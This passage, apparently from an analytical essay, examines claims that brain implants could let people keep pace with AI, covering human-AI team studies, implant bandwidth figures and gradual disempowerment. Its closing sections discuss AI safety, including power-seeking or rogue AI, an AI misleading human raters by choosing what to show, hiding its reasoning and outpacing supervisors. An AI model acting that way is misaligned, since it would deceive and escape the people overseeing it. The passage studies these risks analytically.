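Most of that research predates the spread of chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis with generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. They collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35.

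The second of those figures comes from only 171 comparisons, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some details may be wrong. Still, the shortfall persists with newer AI. Teams did better on both measures when the human and the AI handled different parts of the work, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments might explain this.

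*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion about decisions with a checkable answer. It finds that adding a human where the AI is already stronger has repeatedly made results worse, unless someone designed the collaboration carefully. The paper relies on the 2024 figures, so it adds little independent support.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes one exception, an experiment on managing stock in which adding a person improved results even with a capable AI. A conventional planning algorithm made the first recommendation. The experiment then compared three arrangements: people working from that recommendation, a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) working from it alone, and people making the final decision after both the algorithm and the model had contributed. Averaged over three test cases, the third arrangement scored 0.534, about 10 per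 cent better than the 0.484 scored by the better of the other two. The difference is very unlikely to be chance.

These experiments gave people help through ordinary devices, so they can't show how someone with an intelligence-raising implant would perform. A faster link might help if slow communication is what holds the pair back. But the people judging hotel reviews already had the AI's answer in front of them. If Vaccaro and her co-authors are right, these people had trouble knowing when to believe the answer, and would have had the same trouble if it had come through an electrode. An implant that improved their judgement might have helped. The experiments also provide little evidence about the long run, since most measured how well people did a particular task, not what happened to their skills or careers over years.

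### Altman's two species

Altman's own argument is that two species which both want to be dominant will come into conflict. That argument is not about wages. It could be true even if merged people were useless at work, so the experiments don't count against it.

The first claim is that AI is a species. This is biologically wrong, since AI systems don't breed; companies build, copy and retire them. The word matters because the argument treats a species as one side in a fight, and humans, who have fought their wars against each other, have hardly ever been one side. AI systems working for rival companies and governments might be just as divided. But thousands of copies of a single system might cooperate better than people do, in which case Altman would be right to think of them as one side.

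Altman also assumes that AI would want to dominate, but he gives no evidence for this in the essay. The closest he comes is to remark that an AI might find the differences between humans and bonobos "barely worth discussing". Such an AI would be contemptuous of humans, but it might not want to dominate them. Animals compete because evolution favoured the ones that did, whereas an AI's goals depend on how people build and train it. Altman doesn't use the more careful arguments that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to seek power.

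If he is right that AI would want to dominate, joining one's mind to it seems odd. Successful alignment would also prevent the conflict, without requiring people to merge with AI.

Finally, for the argument to work, merging has to leave only one party, so everyone would have to merge and no AI could be left running on its own. Otherwise there would be three parties instead of two: people who had merged, people who had refused, and AI systems not attached to anyone's brain, which companies would still have strong reasons to build. Even if everyone did merge, it wouldn't follow that "all members care about the well-being of everyone else", as Altman hopes, since humans already belong to one species and don't behave that way.

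The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) compares Altman's picture of "one team" with the Borg, the science-fiction collective that absorbs everyone it meets. It also discusses stories in which merging reduces the number of people, in one case potentially to a single person. A merger like that would end the conflict by leaving no separate parties, which is presumably not what Altman meant by a team.

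### Losing influence without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without conflict and without any AI wanting power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people's work. The people in charge therefore have to keep everyone else reasonably healthy, educated and content.

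AI would remove the need for that work. Companies that insisted on close human supervision would fall behind companies that let AI decide. Wages would shrink as a share of the economy, leaving people with less to spend and less influence over what businesses make. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to please the public, as governments with large oil revenues do now. If its police and soldiers were automated, it would also have less to fear from its citizens.

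Each loss would make the next harder to resist, because the companies that gained money could use it to influence laws and public opinion. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but decide very little. In the severe version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

Companies and governments are in the same kind of race as the two workers. Kulveit and his co-authors quote a 2024 article on competition between states, in which MacInnes and colleagues argue that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". That seems to support merging, because people with implants might be effective enough that companies and governments would still need them.

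Merging would help only if a person with an AI did better than the AI alone. If not, a company that insisted on hiring merged people would be at the same competitive disadvantage as one that insisted on human managers.

If merged people did have an advantage for a time, competition would then favor relying less on whichever part of them was slower. Workers who let the machine part decide would get more done than workers who stopped to think, so the human part of each worker would lose influence, much as human managers would have lost it in the office. Kurzweil expected the biological part of a hybrid brain to become trivial, and competition would be one way for that to happen.

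Uploading would replace slow brain tissue, but people would still compete. Kulveit and his co-authors discuss a 2016 book by the economist Robin Hanson, in which uploaded people run an economy too fast for anyone else to compete in. They also compete with one another, until most of the population consists of short-lived copies of a few extremely productive individuals. This is speculation, but it is a reasonable guess at what would happen if people merged with AI and kept competing.

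Kulveit and his co-authors suggest several remedies, including AI delegates that would advocate for people's interests and keep pace with the competition. This is the remedy closest to merging. It requires no surgery, but someone would have to make sure the delegates stayed loyal.

The whole account is open to doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted. The merge claim assumes much the same, so an interruption would weaken both. Kulveit and his co-authors also rely mostly on reasoning about incentives. They predicted that workers' share of national income would fall, but noted that in the US it had stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century.

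### Who could afford it

No company sells an implant that makes a healthy person better at their job, so nobody knows what one would cost. But if only one of the two workers could afford it, she would end with 12 and he with 6. If a better model came out the following year, she could buy it more easily than he could, and the gap might keep growing.

Torres expects the very rich to reserve merging for themselves, and points to their gated communities and bunkers as signs of what they want. This is a guess about motives, and a company selling an implant would ordinarily want as many customers as possible, which is how phones spread. But Torres also asks who would own the computers that uploaded minds run on. Ownership would matter even if everyone could afford to merge, because a person whose mind ran on someone else's computer would be in a very weak position if the owner raised the price.

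In the illustration, each worker gains 4 from augmenting, regardless of what the other does, so a seller with no competitors could charge almost 4. Both workers would still buy, and each would end with little more than 6. They would have equal access but be nearly as badly off as someone who had been left behind. If the government paid for the augmentations instead, both workers would be back at 10, and taxpayers would have paid for something that left neither worker better off than before.

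Some people would be unable or unwilling to merge. Hyperdimensional mentions medical, family and religious reasons for refusing. These people might hope to live on investments in AI companies, but Kulveit and his co-authors cite Beren Millidge's warning that owning capital does not protect people's power when technology changes quickly. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting in a strong position.

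### What law and agreement could do

Both workers would be better off if they agreed not to augment. But each could then gain 2 by breaking the agreement, so somebody would have to check that they kept it and penalize them if they didn't. A tax of more than 2 on augmentation would also work, because neither worker would then gain by augmenting. A law against employers demanding implants would not help, because no employer demands them in the example and customers would still go to the augmented worker.

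This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a right to refuse will be enough to protect people. Ball calls merging a matter of personal liberty and is deeply skeptical of regulating it, yet he concludes that "government intervention of some kind" will be needed to protect people who opt out, because markets won't do it. He doesn't say what kind, but on the figures in the example, it would have to change what people earn, either by making augmentation less profitable or by replacing some of the income people lose by refusing it.

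Ordinary chess tournaments forbid players to consult engines, so people can still make a living at the game even though a program on a phone could beat them. The rule works partly because audiences want to watch people play. A business that needs its accounts done has no such preference, and if one country banned augmented accountants, the business could send the work to another.

Rules about merging also do not restrict AI that needs no human partner. For that, Kulveit and his co-authors suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing the income from AI to pay for human participation in important kinds of work. These measures would reduce the pressure to merge by keeping a place for people who have not merged. They would sometimes make the work worse, as giving people the final say did with the hotel reviews.

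The more such a rule costs, the harder companies will try to get around it, and countries that refuse it may grow richer than those that adopt it. Kulveit and his co-authors therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and think they would depend on international coordination. Altman also called for worldwide coordination, so that the merge would go well. If governments could manage that, they might also be able to agree to limit the race, and people would have less reason to merge.

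## Could a brain implant keep a person level with AI?

Musk thinks people will fall behind AI partly because they communicate too slowly. In 2018 he said that "we have a bandwidth problem" and that fingers were too slow. Bandwidth here means the amount of information sent per second, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely options takes about ten bits, because ten yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it.

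In his August 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Musk supposed that an AI might communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second, while a person manages a few bits. In his view, faster communication between them would keep the AI from losing interest in people. He expected Neuralink's implants to reach perhaps 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and "maybe" a megabit (a million bits) per second in five years.

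People communicate more slowly than computers. An implant would fix this only if the delay comes from typing and speaking rather than from thinking. Otherwise, a faster connection would go mostly unused while the person thought of something to send.

### Musk's arithmetic

Musk told Fridman that a person averages less than one bit per second over a whole day. He said that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens in a day. A token is a unit of text that language models process, usually a word or part of one.

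The calculation treats each token as one bit, which is too low. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) use an estimate of about one bit per character for English. The figure is low because readers can guess many letters from the ones before them. At five characters to a word, a word carries about five bits. If Musk's tokens are whole words, someone who communicated 86,400 of them in a day would average about five bits per second, not one.

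Musk's conclusion may still be true of quiet people. At five bits a word, a person would have to speak 17,280 words a day to average one bit per second. That would take 108 minutes of uninterrupted talk at 160 words per minute, a recommended speed for narration. Zheng and Meister also list a much higher estimate for speech, 39 bits per second, from a study of 17 languages. At that rate, 37 minutes of talk would be enough, and a schoolteacher would exceed Musk's limit in a morning.

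A daily average is a poor guide to whether people need a faster channel. It includes the hours when they are asleep or have nothing to send, when an implant would not help. Similarly, an office telephone is silent for most of the day, but that doesn't mean the line is too slow.

The comparison with computers is even weaker. The megabit per second that Musk hopes for is a million times slower than a terabit per second. At ten bits per second, a person would need about 3,200 years to send what an AI could send in one second at a terabit per second. At a megabit per second, it would take eleven and a half days. That would be an enormous improvement, but an AI that found ordinary speech intolerably slow would probably find this too slow as well.

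Musk also measures people and machines differently. For people, he counts only what they mean to convey, while a terabit per second is the kind of figure used for raw data passing along a cable. People aren't slow when measured by raw data. Zheng and Meister estimate that the six million light-detecting cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

The gap is smaller if we count only meaningful content on both sides. An AI writing English also produces about one bit per character, so a program that wrote a thousand times as fast as an expert typist would send about 10,000 bits per second, one hundred-millionth of a terabit per second. A thousandfold lead is still very large, and AI systems could exceed this rate by exchanging things other than English. But Musk's "terabits" do not measure how far ahead an AI would be in anything a person might want to discuss with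 it.

### How researchers measure the speed of an implant

A common test of a BCI shows the user a set of targets on a screen. The user tries to move a cursor to the right one and select it, over and over, until the time runs out. *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding* scores such a test as

B = log₂(N) × max(S − F, 0) / T

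where N is the number of targets, S the number of successes, F the number of failures and T the time in seconds. For cursor tests, researchers often write log₂(N − 1) instead, on the reasoning that a real keyboard must give up one key for deleting mistakes. The logarithm is the number of bits in one selection. Failures count against successes because a user who picks the wrong letter has to make another selection to remove it, and the "max" keeps the score from falling below zero.

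Suppose a user faces N = 36 targets and makes 40 correct selections and 4 wrong ones in 60 seconds. With N − 1, each selection counts as log₂(35), or 5.13 bits. Subtracting the 4 wrong selections from the 40 correct ones leaves 36, or 0.6 per second, so the rate is 5.13 × 0.6, or about 3.1 bits per second. Using N instead of N − 1 also gives about 3.1.

The score depends on the test as well as on the implant. With 900 targets in place of 36, the same 40 hits and 4 misses would score 5.9 bits per second. But smaller targets are harder to hit, so a company can look for the grid on which its users score best. Other tests use other formulas. Neuralink says that able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, while *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports between 4.8 and 6.4 on one such test. The Brainfingers device, which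 needs no surgery, scored less than 0.5 in the same experiment.

In some systems, the brain's response limits the speed. One kind of speller flashes the rows and columns of a grid of 36 characters and looks for the P300, a brain response that follows about 300 milliseconds after the flash the user was waiting for. Each selection conveys at most 5.17 bits. According to *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models*, a set of twelve flashes takes 1.5 seconds, and a selection realistically needs at least two sets. The maximum rate is therefore about 3.4 bits per second with one set, or 1.7 with two, and better word-prediction software cannot raise the number of bits in a selection.

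The cursor formula also assumes that every target is equally likely, but some English letters are more common than others. Someone who types 40 words a minute sends about 3.3 bits per second if each character carries one bit. The same typing would count as almost 16 bits per second if every letter were an independent and equally likely choice from an alphabet of 26. A cursor record and a typing record are therefore comparable only if both were calculated the same way.

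### What patients have done

In the Fridman transcript, Musk says that Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had reached "a bit per second" by August 2024, with perhaps 10 or 15 per cent of his electrodes working, and calls this twice the world record. He almost certainly said "eight bits per second". The transcript carries a warning that it may contain errors, and the previous record cannot have been half a bit per second, because Zheng and Meister give a rate of 1.5 bits per second for a 2021 implant that decoded imagined handwriting.

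Since then, some Neuralink trial participants have matched the speed of able-bodied mouse users. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reported in January that 21 people were enrolled in the company's trials, and that one of them passed 10 bits per second in his first week. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French account of the company's announcements, adds that several others reached 8 to 10 bits per second, the range of able-bodied mouse users. Participants typed up to 40 words a minute by matching ten letters to ten imagined fingers.

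All these figures come from Neuralink, which publicises its best users. Some of the electrode threads pulled back from Arbaugh's brain, though Tesla Mag reports that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants after Neuralink made changes. Neuralink says it has recorded no serious adverse events related to the device.

Neuralink claimed a new performance record on 1 October 2026, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. The company had used more than 50,000 hours of recordings to train software that no longer has to learn a user's brain signals from scratch at the start of each task. In one experiment, it kept 99 per cent of a model trained on one participant fixed, and the model worked better for a second participant than that person's existing system. If this works for more people, new users may need much less practice.

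By November the number of participants had passed 30. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, and Dent (2026), in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial in people with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. A pivotal trial is a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. The implant is still experimental, and Neuralink has not said how many people will take part or how long the trial will run.

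Controlling a cursor may not be the best use of an implant. *Did Neuralink make the wrong bet?*, a Verge article copied by Techyes, argues that the field is moving toward restoring speech. Speech implants record from the part of the brain that controls the muscles of the mouth and throat, and software turns the signals into words as the patient tries to speak. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reports that two systems from 2023 reached 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with 160 in natural conversation. The faster system had a vocabulary of only 1,024 words, compared with 125,000 for the slower one.

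The best evidence on living with such an implant comes from Casey Harrell, a 47-year-old man with ALS whose speech is very hard to understand. Surgeons implanted 256 electrodes in his brain in 2023. UC Davis Health (2026) reported that over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and communicated close to two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute. At that speed, two million words take about 600 hours. For the other 3,200 hours, the system was running while he was presumably listening, thinking or doing something else.

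Typing by imagined finger movements is slower but very accurate. Mass General Brigham reported on two participants in the BrainGate trial, one with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury, who needed as few as 30 sentences to set up the device. The faster participant typed 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. Blackwell (2026) dates the result to March 2026 and calculates that his speed was 81 per cent of the average smartphone typing speed for people his age.

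The table converts these results to the same unit by counting each word as five bits. The bit figures are therefore rough, and the Neuralink row cannot be compared with the company's cursor scores.

| System and date | Reported speed | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting, 2021 | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 | Zheng and Meister |
| Imagined typing, BrainGate, March 2026 | 22 words a minute, faster of two people | 1.8 | Mass General Brigham |
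| Imagined fingers, Neuralink, January 2026 | up to 40 words a minute | 3.3 | Tesla Mag |
| Attempted speech, Harrell, reported June 2026 | 56 words a minute on average | 4.7 | UC Davis Health |
| Attempted speech, large vocabulary, 2023 | 62 words a minute | 5.2 | Zheng and Meister |
| Expert typist, no implant | 120 words a minute | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Narration, no implant | 160 words a minute | 13 | Zheng and Meister |

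These speeds are life-changing for a person who cannot speak or move, but for a healthy person every implant in the table would be slower than talking. This is to be expected, because the implants decode attempts to move a hand or a mouth, and a healthy person's already work. To reach Musk's megabit by 2029, Neuralink would have to raise its January cursor score about 100,000-fold.

Better software will close some of the gap with natural speech. Zhang et al. (2026), in *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*, cut the share of wrong words from 24.69 per cent, with the previous method of the same type, to 10.22 per cent. Their system combines brain recordings with a language model that handles audio. The language model helps by working out what the patient probably meant. This works best for predictable words, which carry the least information.

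### Rival implants

Paradromics, which competes with Neuralink and Synchron, claims that its implant transmits more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. It says this is 10 to 20 times the rate Neuralink and BrainGate have shown in clinical trials. It also says its implant is 100 to 200 times faster than Synchron's, which sits inside a blood vessel and so avoids opening the skull. That would put Synchron's device at about one bit per second.

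Paradromics measured how much information the device collected in benchmark testing, over ten months after implantation, whereas its rivals' figures come from patients choosing targets. A rate of 200 bits per second is therefore encouraging for the hardware, but it doesn't show how fast a patient could communicate with it.

Science Corporation, another rival, has focused on restoring sight with an implant in the eye. The implant's success depends on whether patients can see and read again, which a test of cursor control wouldn't measure.

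### Merge Labs and ultrasound

Altman's company, Merge Labs, wants to read far more of the brain than electrodes can, and eventually without surgery. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says Merge Labs' devices are meant to connect with the brain at "much higher bandwidth" and use AI to interpret what the user intends from "limited and noisy signals".

Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* describes the plan. Electrodes give the clearest signal when they are right beside a neuron, but they detect only nearby cells, and pushing them deeper risks damage and scarring. Ultrasound can travel many centimetres into the brain. Sumner Norman, one of the founders, says it can resolve details of about 100 microns, a tenth of a millimetre, at that depth. A cube of brain tissue that size contains dozens of neurons, so ultrasound alone would not show clearly what each one is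 doing.

Merge Labs hopes to sharpen the ultrasound picture with a treatment that would get neurons to carry "molecular reporters", proteins that reveal a cell's activity in a form ultrasound can pick up. When a neuron fired, its proteins would alter the returning sound. A device would detect the change, and software would work out what the person was trying to do. Sound might also be able to influence neurons, which would let the device send information to the brain as well as read it.

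Most of this does not exist in a form usable in an ordinary medical device. The ultrasound hardware would have to become smaller and more powerful. The company hasn't said how it would get the proteins into the brain, though Core Memory presumes it would use gene therapy. No current gene therapy could spread widely enough through an adult brain, and making enough for one person would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Early versions of the device might sit on the membrane around the brain, which would still require surgery. Alex Blania, another founder, said there was "still a lot of scientific risk" and that the work would probably take many years.

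Norman argues that restoring lost abilities and adding new ones "live on a continuum". He may be right about reading more neurons, but doing so would not necessarily give a person more to say.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister collected measurements from most of a century and found that people process information at about 10 bits per second in almost everything they do. An expert typist working at 120 words a minute produces 10 bits per second. Top players of the computer game *StarCraft* manage about 10, and very good *Tetris* players about 7.

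"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" argues that slow hands are not the main limit on how fast people process information. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In one world record of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds studying the cube. It has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits in that time, or 11.8 bits per second, before making a turn. Competitors spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, whereas turning would take far longer if slow hands were the main limit.

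Memory contests give similar rates. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7 bits per second, and one who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 4.9. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister said that perception, movement and language seem to be matched to one another, so neither the fingers nor the voice is a tight bottleneck.

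The senses take in information about a hundred million times faster than a person's overall output of around 10 bits per second. Even a single neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can transmit at that rate. Zheng and Meister do not know why the output is so low, but they suspect it has to do with people thinking about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, though considering them all at once would give them a great advantage.

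People feel that their thoughts are much richer than anything they can say, which Zheng and Meister call the "Musk illusion". A person *could* have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, and this feels like having them all. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second no matter how many electrodes he had, so a telephone would work just as well.

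"The Unbearable Slowness of Being: Why do we live at 10 bits/s?" makes a very strong case against people communicating at a megabit per second through an implant, but a weaker one for a human limit of exactly 10 bits per second. Its estimates range from about 5 bits per second for simple reaction tests to 28–45 for reading and 30–50 for recognising objects in half a second. An implant that let people communicate at the top of that range would be several times faster than typing, and many people would want one, but it would still be about 20,000 times slower than a megabit per second.

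### Is the limit really in the brain?

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, thinks the estimate leaves out too much. He called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). People constantly make small corrections as they walk without being aware of them.

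Matt Angle of the brain-implant company Paradromics, who has an interest in the answer, makes a similar point in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He considers 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, updated ten times a second. Describing the body's posture then takes 14 × log₂(10) × 10, or about 465 bits per second. A paralysed person who wants to move a robotic arm gracefully, rather than just tell a robot to fetch a beer, may need an implant that carries much more than 10 bits per second.

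This is a good reason to build better implants, but it does little to support Musk's argument. The unconscious corrections that keep someone upright would not help that person follow an AI's reasoning or tell it what to do. Angle seems to agree. He writes that if Zheng and Meister are right, the body does not hold the mind back, and "The best candidate for replacement may be—our thinking."

He also explains why an implant might need a high data rate even though the mind is slow. It may have to record a great deal of brain activity to extract a few reliable bits, just as a speed camera has to take a detailed photograph to read a number that takes only a few bytes to send. More electrodes can therefore make an implant more accurate without making its owner any quicker.

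Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, divides bandwidth into stages to show where the gains stop. An interface records raw brain activity, and software can decode part of it into recognisable states, such as a word the person is preparing to say. Only some of those states are things the person has chosen to express, would confirm if asked, and would take responsibility for. Recording more brain activity improves the later stages at first, by reducing errors and letting patients bypass a slow or damaged route, but eventually the remaining delay is the time the person takes to decide.

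A system might get around this by sending decoded thoughts without waiting for confirmation. Jiang points out that the brain prepares words the person never says and actions the person then cancels. An AI receiving all of them would receive far more information about the person, perhaps megabits' worth. But the person would not have told the AI any of this, and would have no more say than before.

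Jiang is more cautious than Zheng and Meister about where the limit lies. All the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings that nobody has measured. He gives an evolutionary reason to doubt that this stream would be vastly faster. Brain rhythms have kept much the same timing across mammals whose brains differ in size by thousands of times, possibly because that timing is matched to their muscles, which all work at similar speeds.

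The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, whom the paper's acknowledgments mention, thinks that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit, Scientific American reported. He is right to say "may", because no experiment has given a healthy person a very fast implant, and nobody has a good theory of why the limit exists. But anyone who argues for the megabit figure needs some evidence that the hidden stream exists. The feeling of having a rich inner life is weak evidence, since people would also have that feeling if Zheng and Meister's account were correct.

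Meister told Scientific American that the mystery would shrink if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second. Together they would carry 10,000 bits per second, the rate Musk mentioned when Fridman asked him at what point human experience would change. A megabit per second would take 100,000 simultaneous trains of thought. An implant that made this possible would have to change how the brain thinks, and no company has described how a link to a computer would do that.

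### Sending faster and thinking faster

Musk argues as if sending information faster would also make a person think faster. If communicating takes up a fraction *p* of the time a task needs, even an instantaneous link would by itself make the task at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast.

A paralysed woman might need 5 seconds to decide what to say and 45 seconds to spell it out. A perfect implant would eliminate the 45 seconds, making her ten times as fast. A healthy man who needs 5 seconds to decide and 5 to speak would become only twice as fast. Even the blindfolded speedcuber, whose record depended heavily on his hands, would have gained little more than that. If an implant had solved the cube the instant he finished looking at it, his time would have fallen from 12.78 seconds to about 5.5.

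The gain would be smaller still in harder tasks. A correspondence chess player may think for days about a move that takes seconds to send, so sending it faster would not help them win.

Information also has to get into the brain. Musk told Fridman that he usually listens to podcasts at one and a half times normal speed, or double when he is paying attention, and asked him to imagine communicating 10, 100 or 1,000 times faster. Doubling the speed of narration gives about 27 bits per second, roughly the rate of reading. That is a real improvement, but it requires only a phone setting, not an implant. Musk's example does not show that the brain could go from 2 times normal speed to 1,000.

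Musk also thought a faster channel would probably make people "far more verbose", just as programs grew larger once computers had more memory. If so, some of the extra bits would be padding. He acknowledged that having to compress an idea into a few words may help people find what is essential in it.

Some enthusiasts hope that implants will write skills directly into the brain. Jiang thinks this is unlikely for physical skills, because a pianist's ability also depends on the particular hands, muscles and habits of correction developed through practice. Copying the pianist's brain activity into another person would not transfer these. Stimulation might still speed up learning, and Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write in facts or abstract ideas. Writing in facts or ideas would help a person keep up with AI much more than faster typing would, but none of the implants in these trials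 was built to do it.

An implant could also contain or connect to an AI that did some of the thinking. The combined system might be very fast, but the speed would come from the AI, as it does when somebody asks a chatbot to write a report. Whether the person added anything would depend on their judgement, as it did in the experiments on human-AI teams.

Musk has suggested that people might serve as an AI's "source of will", a role that would need very little bandwidth. Choosing one goal out of a million takes about 20 bits, or two seconds at Zheng and Meister's rate. Keeping track of everything the AI then did to achieve that goal would take far more. A wider channel would deliver the reports, but it would not give the person any more time to understand them.

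## Would merging make AI safe?

An implant that left its owner far slower than an AI might still be worth having if it made the AI less dangerous. Musk has suggested this since at least 2017, when he said in Dubai that a fast brain interface "maybe solves the control problem", according to Fortune. Euronews reported that when he presented Neuralink's first device in 2019, he said the company wanted to create a "well-aligned future". Proponents of merging still need to explain why an AI connected to a brain would be safer than the same AI running in a data centre.

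### Musk's plan, as Urban told it

The blogger Tim Urban interviewed Musk and gave the fullest sympathetic explanation of the case for merging in *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a 2017 essay of about 38,000 words on Wait But Why. Two years earlier, Musk had told him that people should not build superintelligent AI at all. By 2017 Musk had decided that his warnings were having no effect and that he would have to help develop AI in a good way. He feared that a small group would monopolise AI and that an AI would go rogue.

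Musk intended OpenAI to prevent a monopoly by publishing its discoveries, so that many people would have powerful AI at about the same time. Neuralink was meant to address the danger of a rogue AI. Musk reasoned that an AI far more intelligent than people might have aims contrary to theirs, and that the more separate it was from them, "the more likely it is to turn on us". With a fast enough link to the brain, he thought, the AI would become a new layer of its user's mind. In his account, the mind already had two layers: the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion and appetite, and the cortex, which thinks and plans. When the AI solved a problem, its user would feel that they had solved it themselves. Billions of these people would then decide the future together.

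Urban admitted he could believe in the new layer only for moments at a time. One night he understood how the AI would *be* him, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, they both ended up confused. The blogger niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, called Urban's essay the most thorough argument of its kind but still could not tell from it how merging was supposed to work.

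Part of the trouble is that the plan contains three separate ideas about how a link would help:

- The AI would learn more exactly what people want.
- People could supervise the AI faster.
- Power over AI would be spread among many people.

Each could be true if the other two were false, and each has its own weaknesses.

### Knowing what people want

An AI that misunderstands its instructions can do great harm, and a better channel between brain and machine would prevent some misunderstandings. Suppose a woman tells a household robot to keep the house quiet tonight, and it plans to disconnect the smoke alarm. If the robot could read her brain, it might learn that the plan would horrify her. Whether it then left the alarm alone would depend on whether its goals took her horror into account.

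Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an AI's understanding of people might not make it safe if it is built in the usual way. The designers give the machine an objective, and nothing makes it take account of anything they left out. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on the book, Russell wrote that such a machine may well be aware of the problems it is causing people and still treat them as "none of its concern".

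Russell proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. They would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. A faster channel would be useful to such a machine because its objective would lead it to act on what it learned. But the machine's design would make it safe, and the channel would only make its estimate of people's preferences more accurate.

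niplav describes a way to build the link into the AI's goals. The AI would show a person various outcomes, the person would signal through a BCI how desirable each one was, and the AI would pursue the outcomes with the highest ratings. This at least connects the person's wishes to what the AI does. But the AI would choose what to show, and a misleading picture of a bad outcome could earn as high a rating as an honest picture of a good one. The person could also give the ratings with a keyboard.

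Musk's idea of people as an AI's "source of will" is a better answer to why an AI would serve anyone. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system but mostly serves it, using enormous ingenuity to get sex and good food. An AI might serve people in the same way.

Musk's analogy offers a real example of a more intelligent system, the cortex, working for a simpler one, the limbic system. But the cortex does this because the two evolved together, in bodies where neither could survive without the other, rather than because the connection between them is fast. A company would build the AI separately and attach it to an adult, and the AI could presumably keep running after that adult died. niplav also calls the comparison "leaky", because the limbic system and the cortex are not well described as two optimisers with different goals, one more intelligent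 than the other.

The cortex also doesn't always do what the limbic system wants. People who want to lose weight take drugs that suppress their appetite, which reduces a limbic desire instead of satisfying it. An AI with the same relationship to its user might change what the user wants if that were easier than providing it. Musk was describing what an AI might do "in a benign scenario", so he assumed much of what a safety argument has to prove.

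Strad, a recent graduate who took comfort in the idea of merging, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that if an AI were part of us, its motives would be tied to ours more strongly than programming could tie them. Strad called this an intuition and encouraged more research. But something can be part of a person and still harm them, as a tumour does.

### Supervising the AI faster

niplav suggests that a connected person might also use the link to follow the AI's reasoning as it happened and notice if it began to hide its thoughts. People might also take over the parts of its work that were most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning, and leave short-term planning to the machine. These proposals are much clearer than "merging", and they would be useful if people could keep up with the AI.

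niplav's main objection is that an implant would speed up supervision only by some fixed factor, while AI keeps improving. Suppose the amount of AI work that needs checking doubles every *D* months, and an implant lets a supervisor check *k* times as much as before. The implant then buys

D × log₂(k) months

before the supervisor is as far behind as they were without it. If the work doubles every year, an implant that doubles the supervisor's speed buys one year, and one that multiplies it by 1,000 buys about ten. Ten years would be well worth having. But the fastest human performance in Zheng and Meister's survey was only about five times the typical rate, and a fivefold gain would buy a little over two years.

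niplav adds that a person at a keyboard can do everything a connected supervisor could do, only more slowly. If nobody knows how to supervise a superintelligent AI safely at ordinary speed, doing the same thing faster will not help much.

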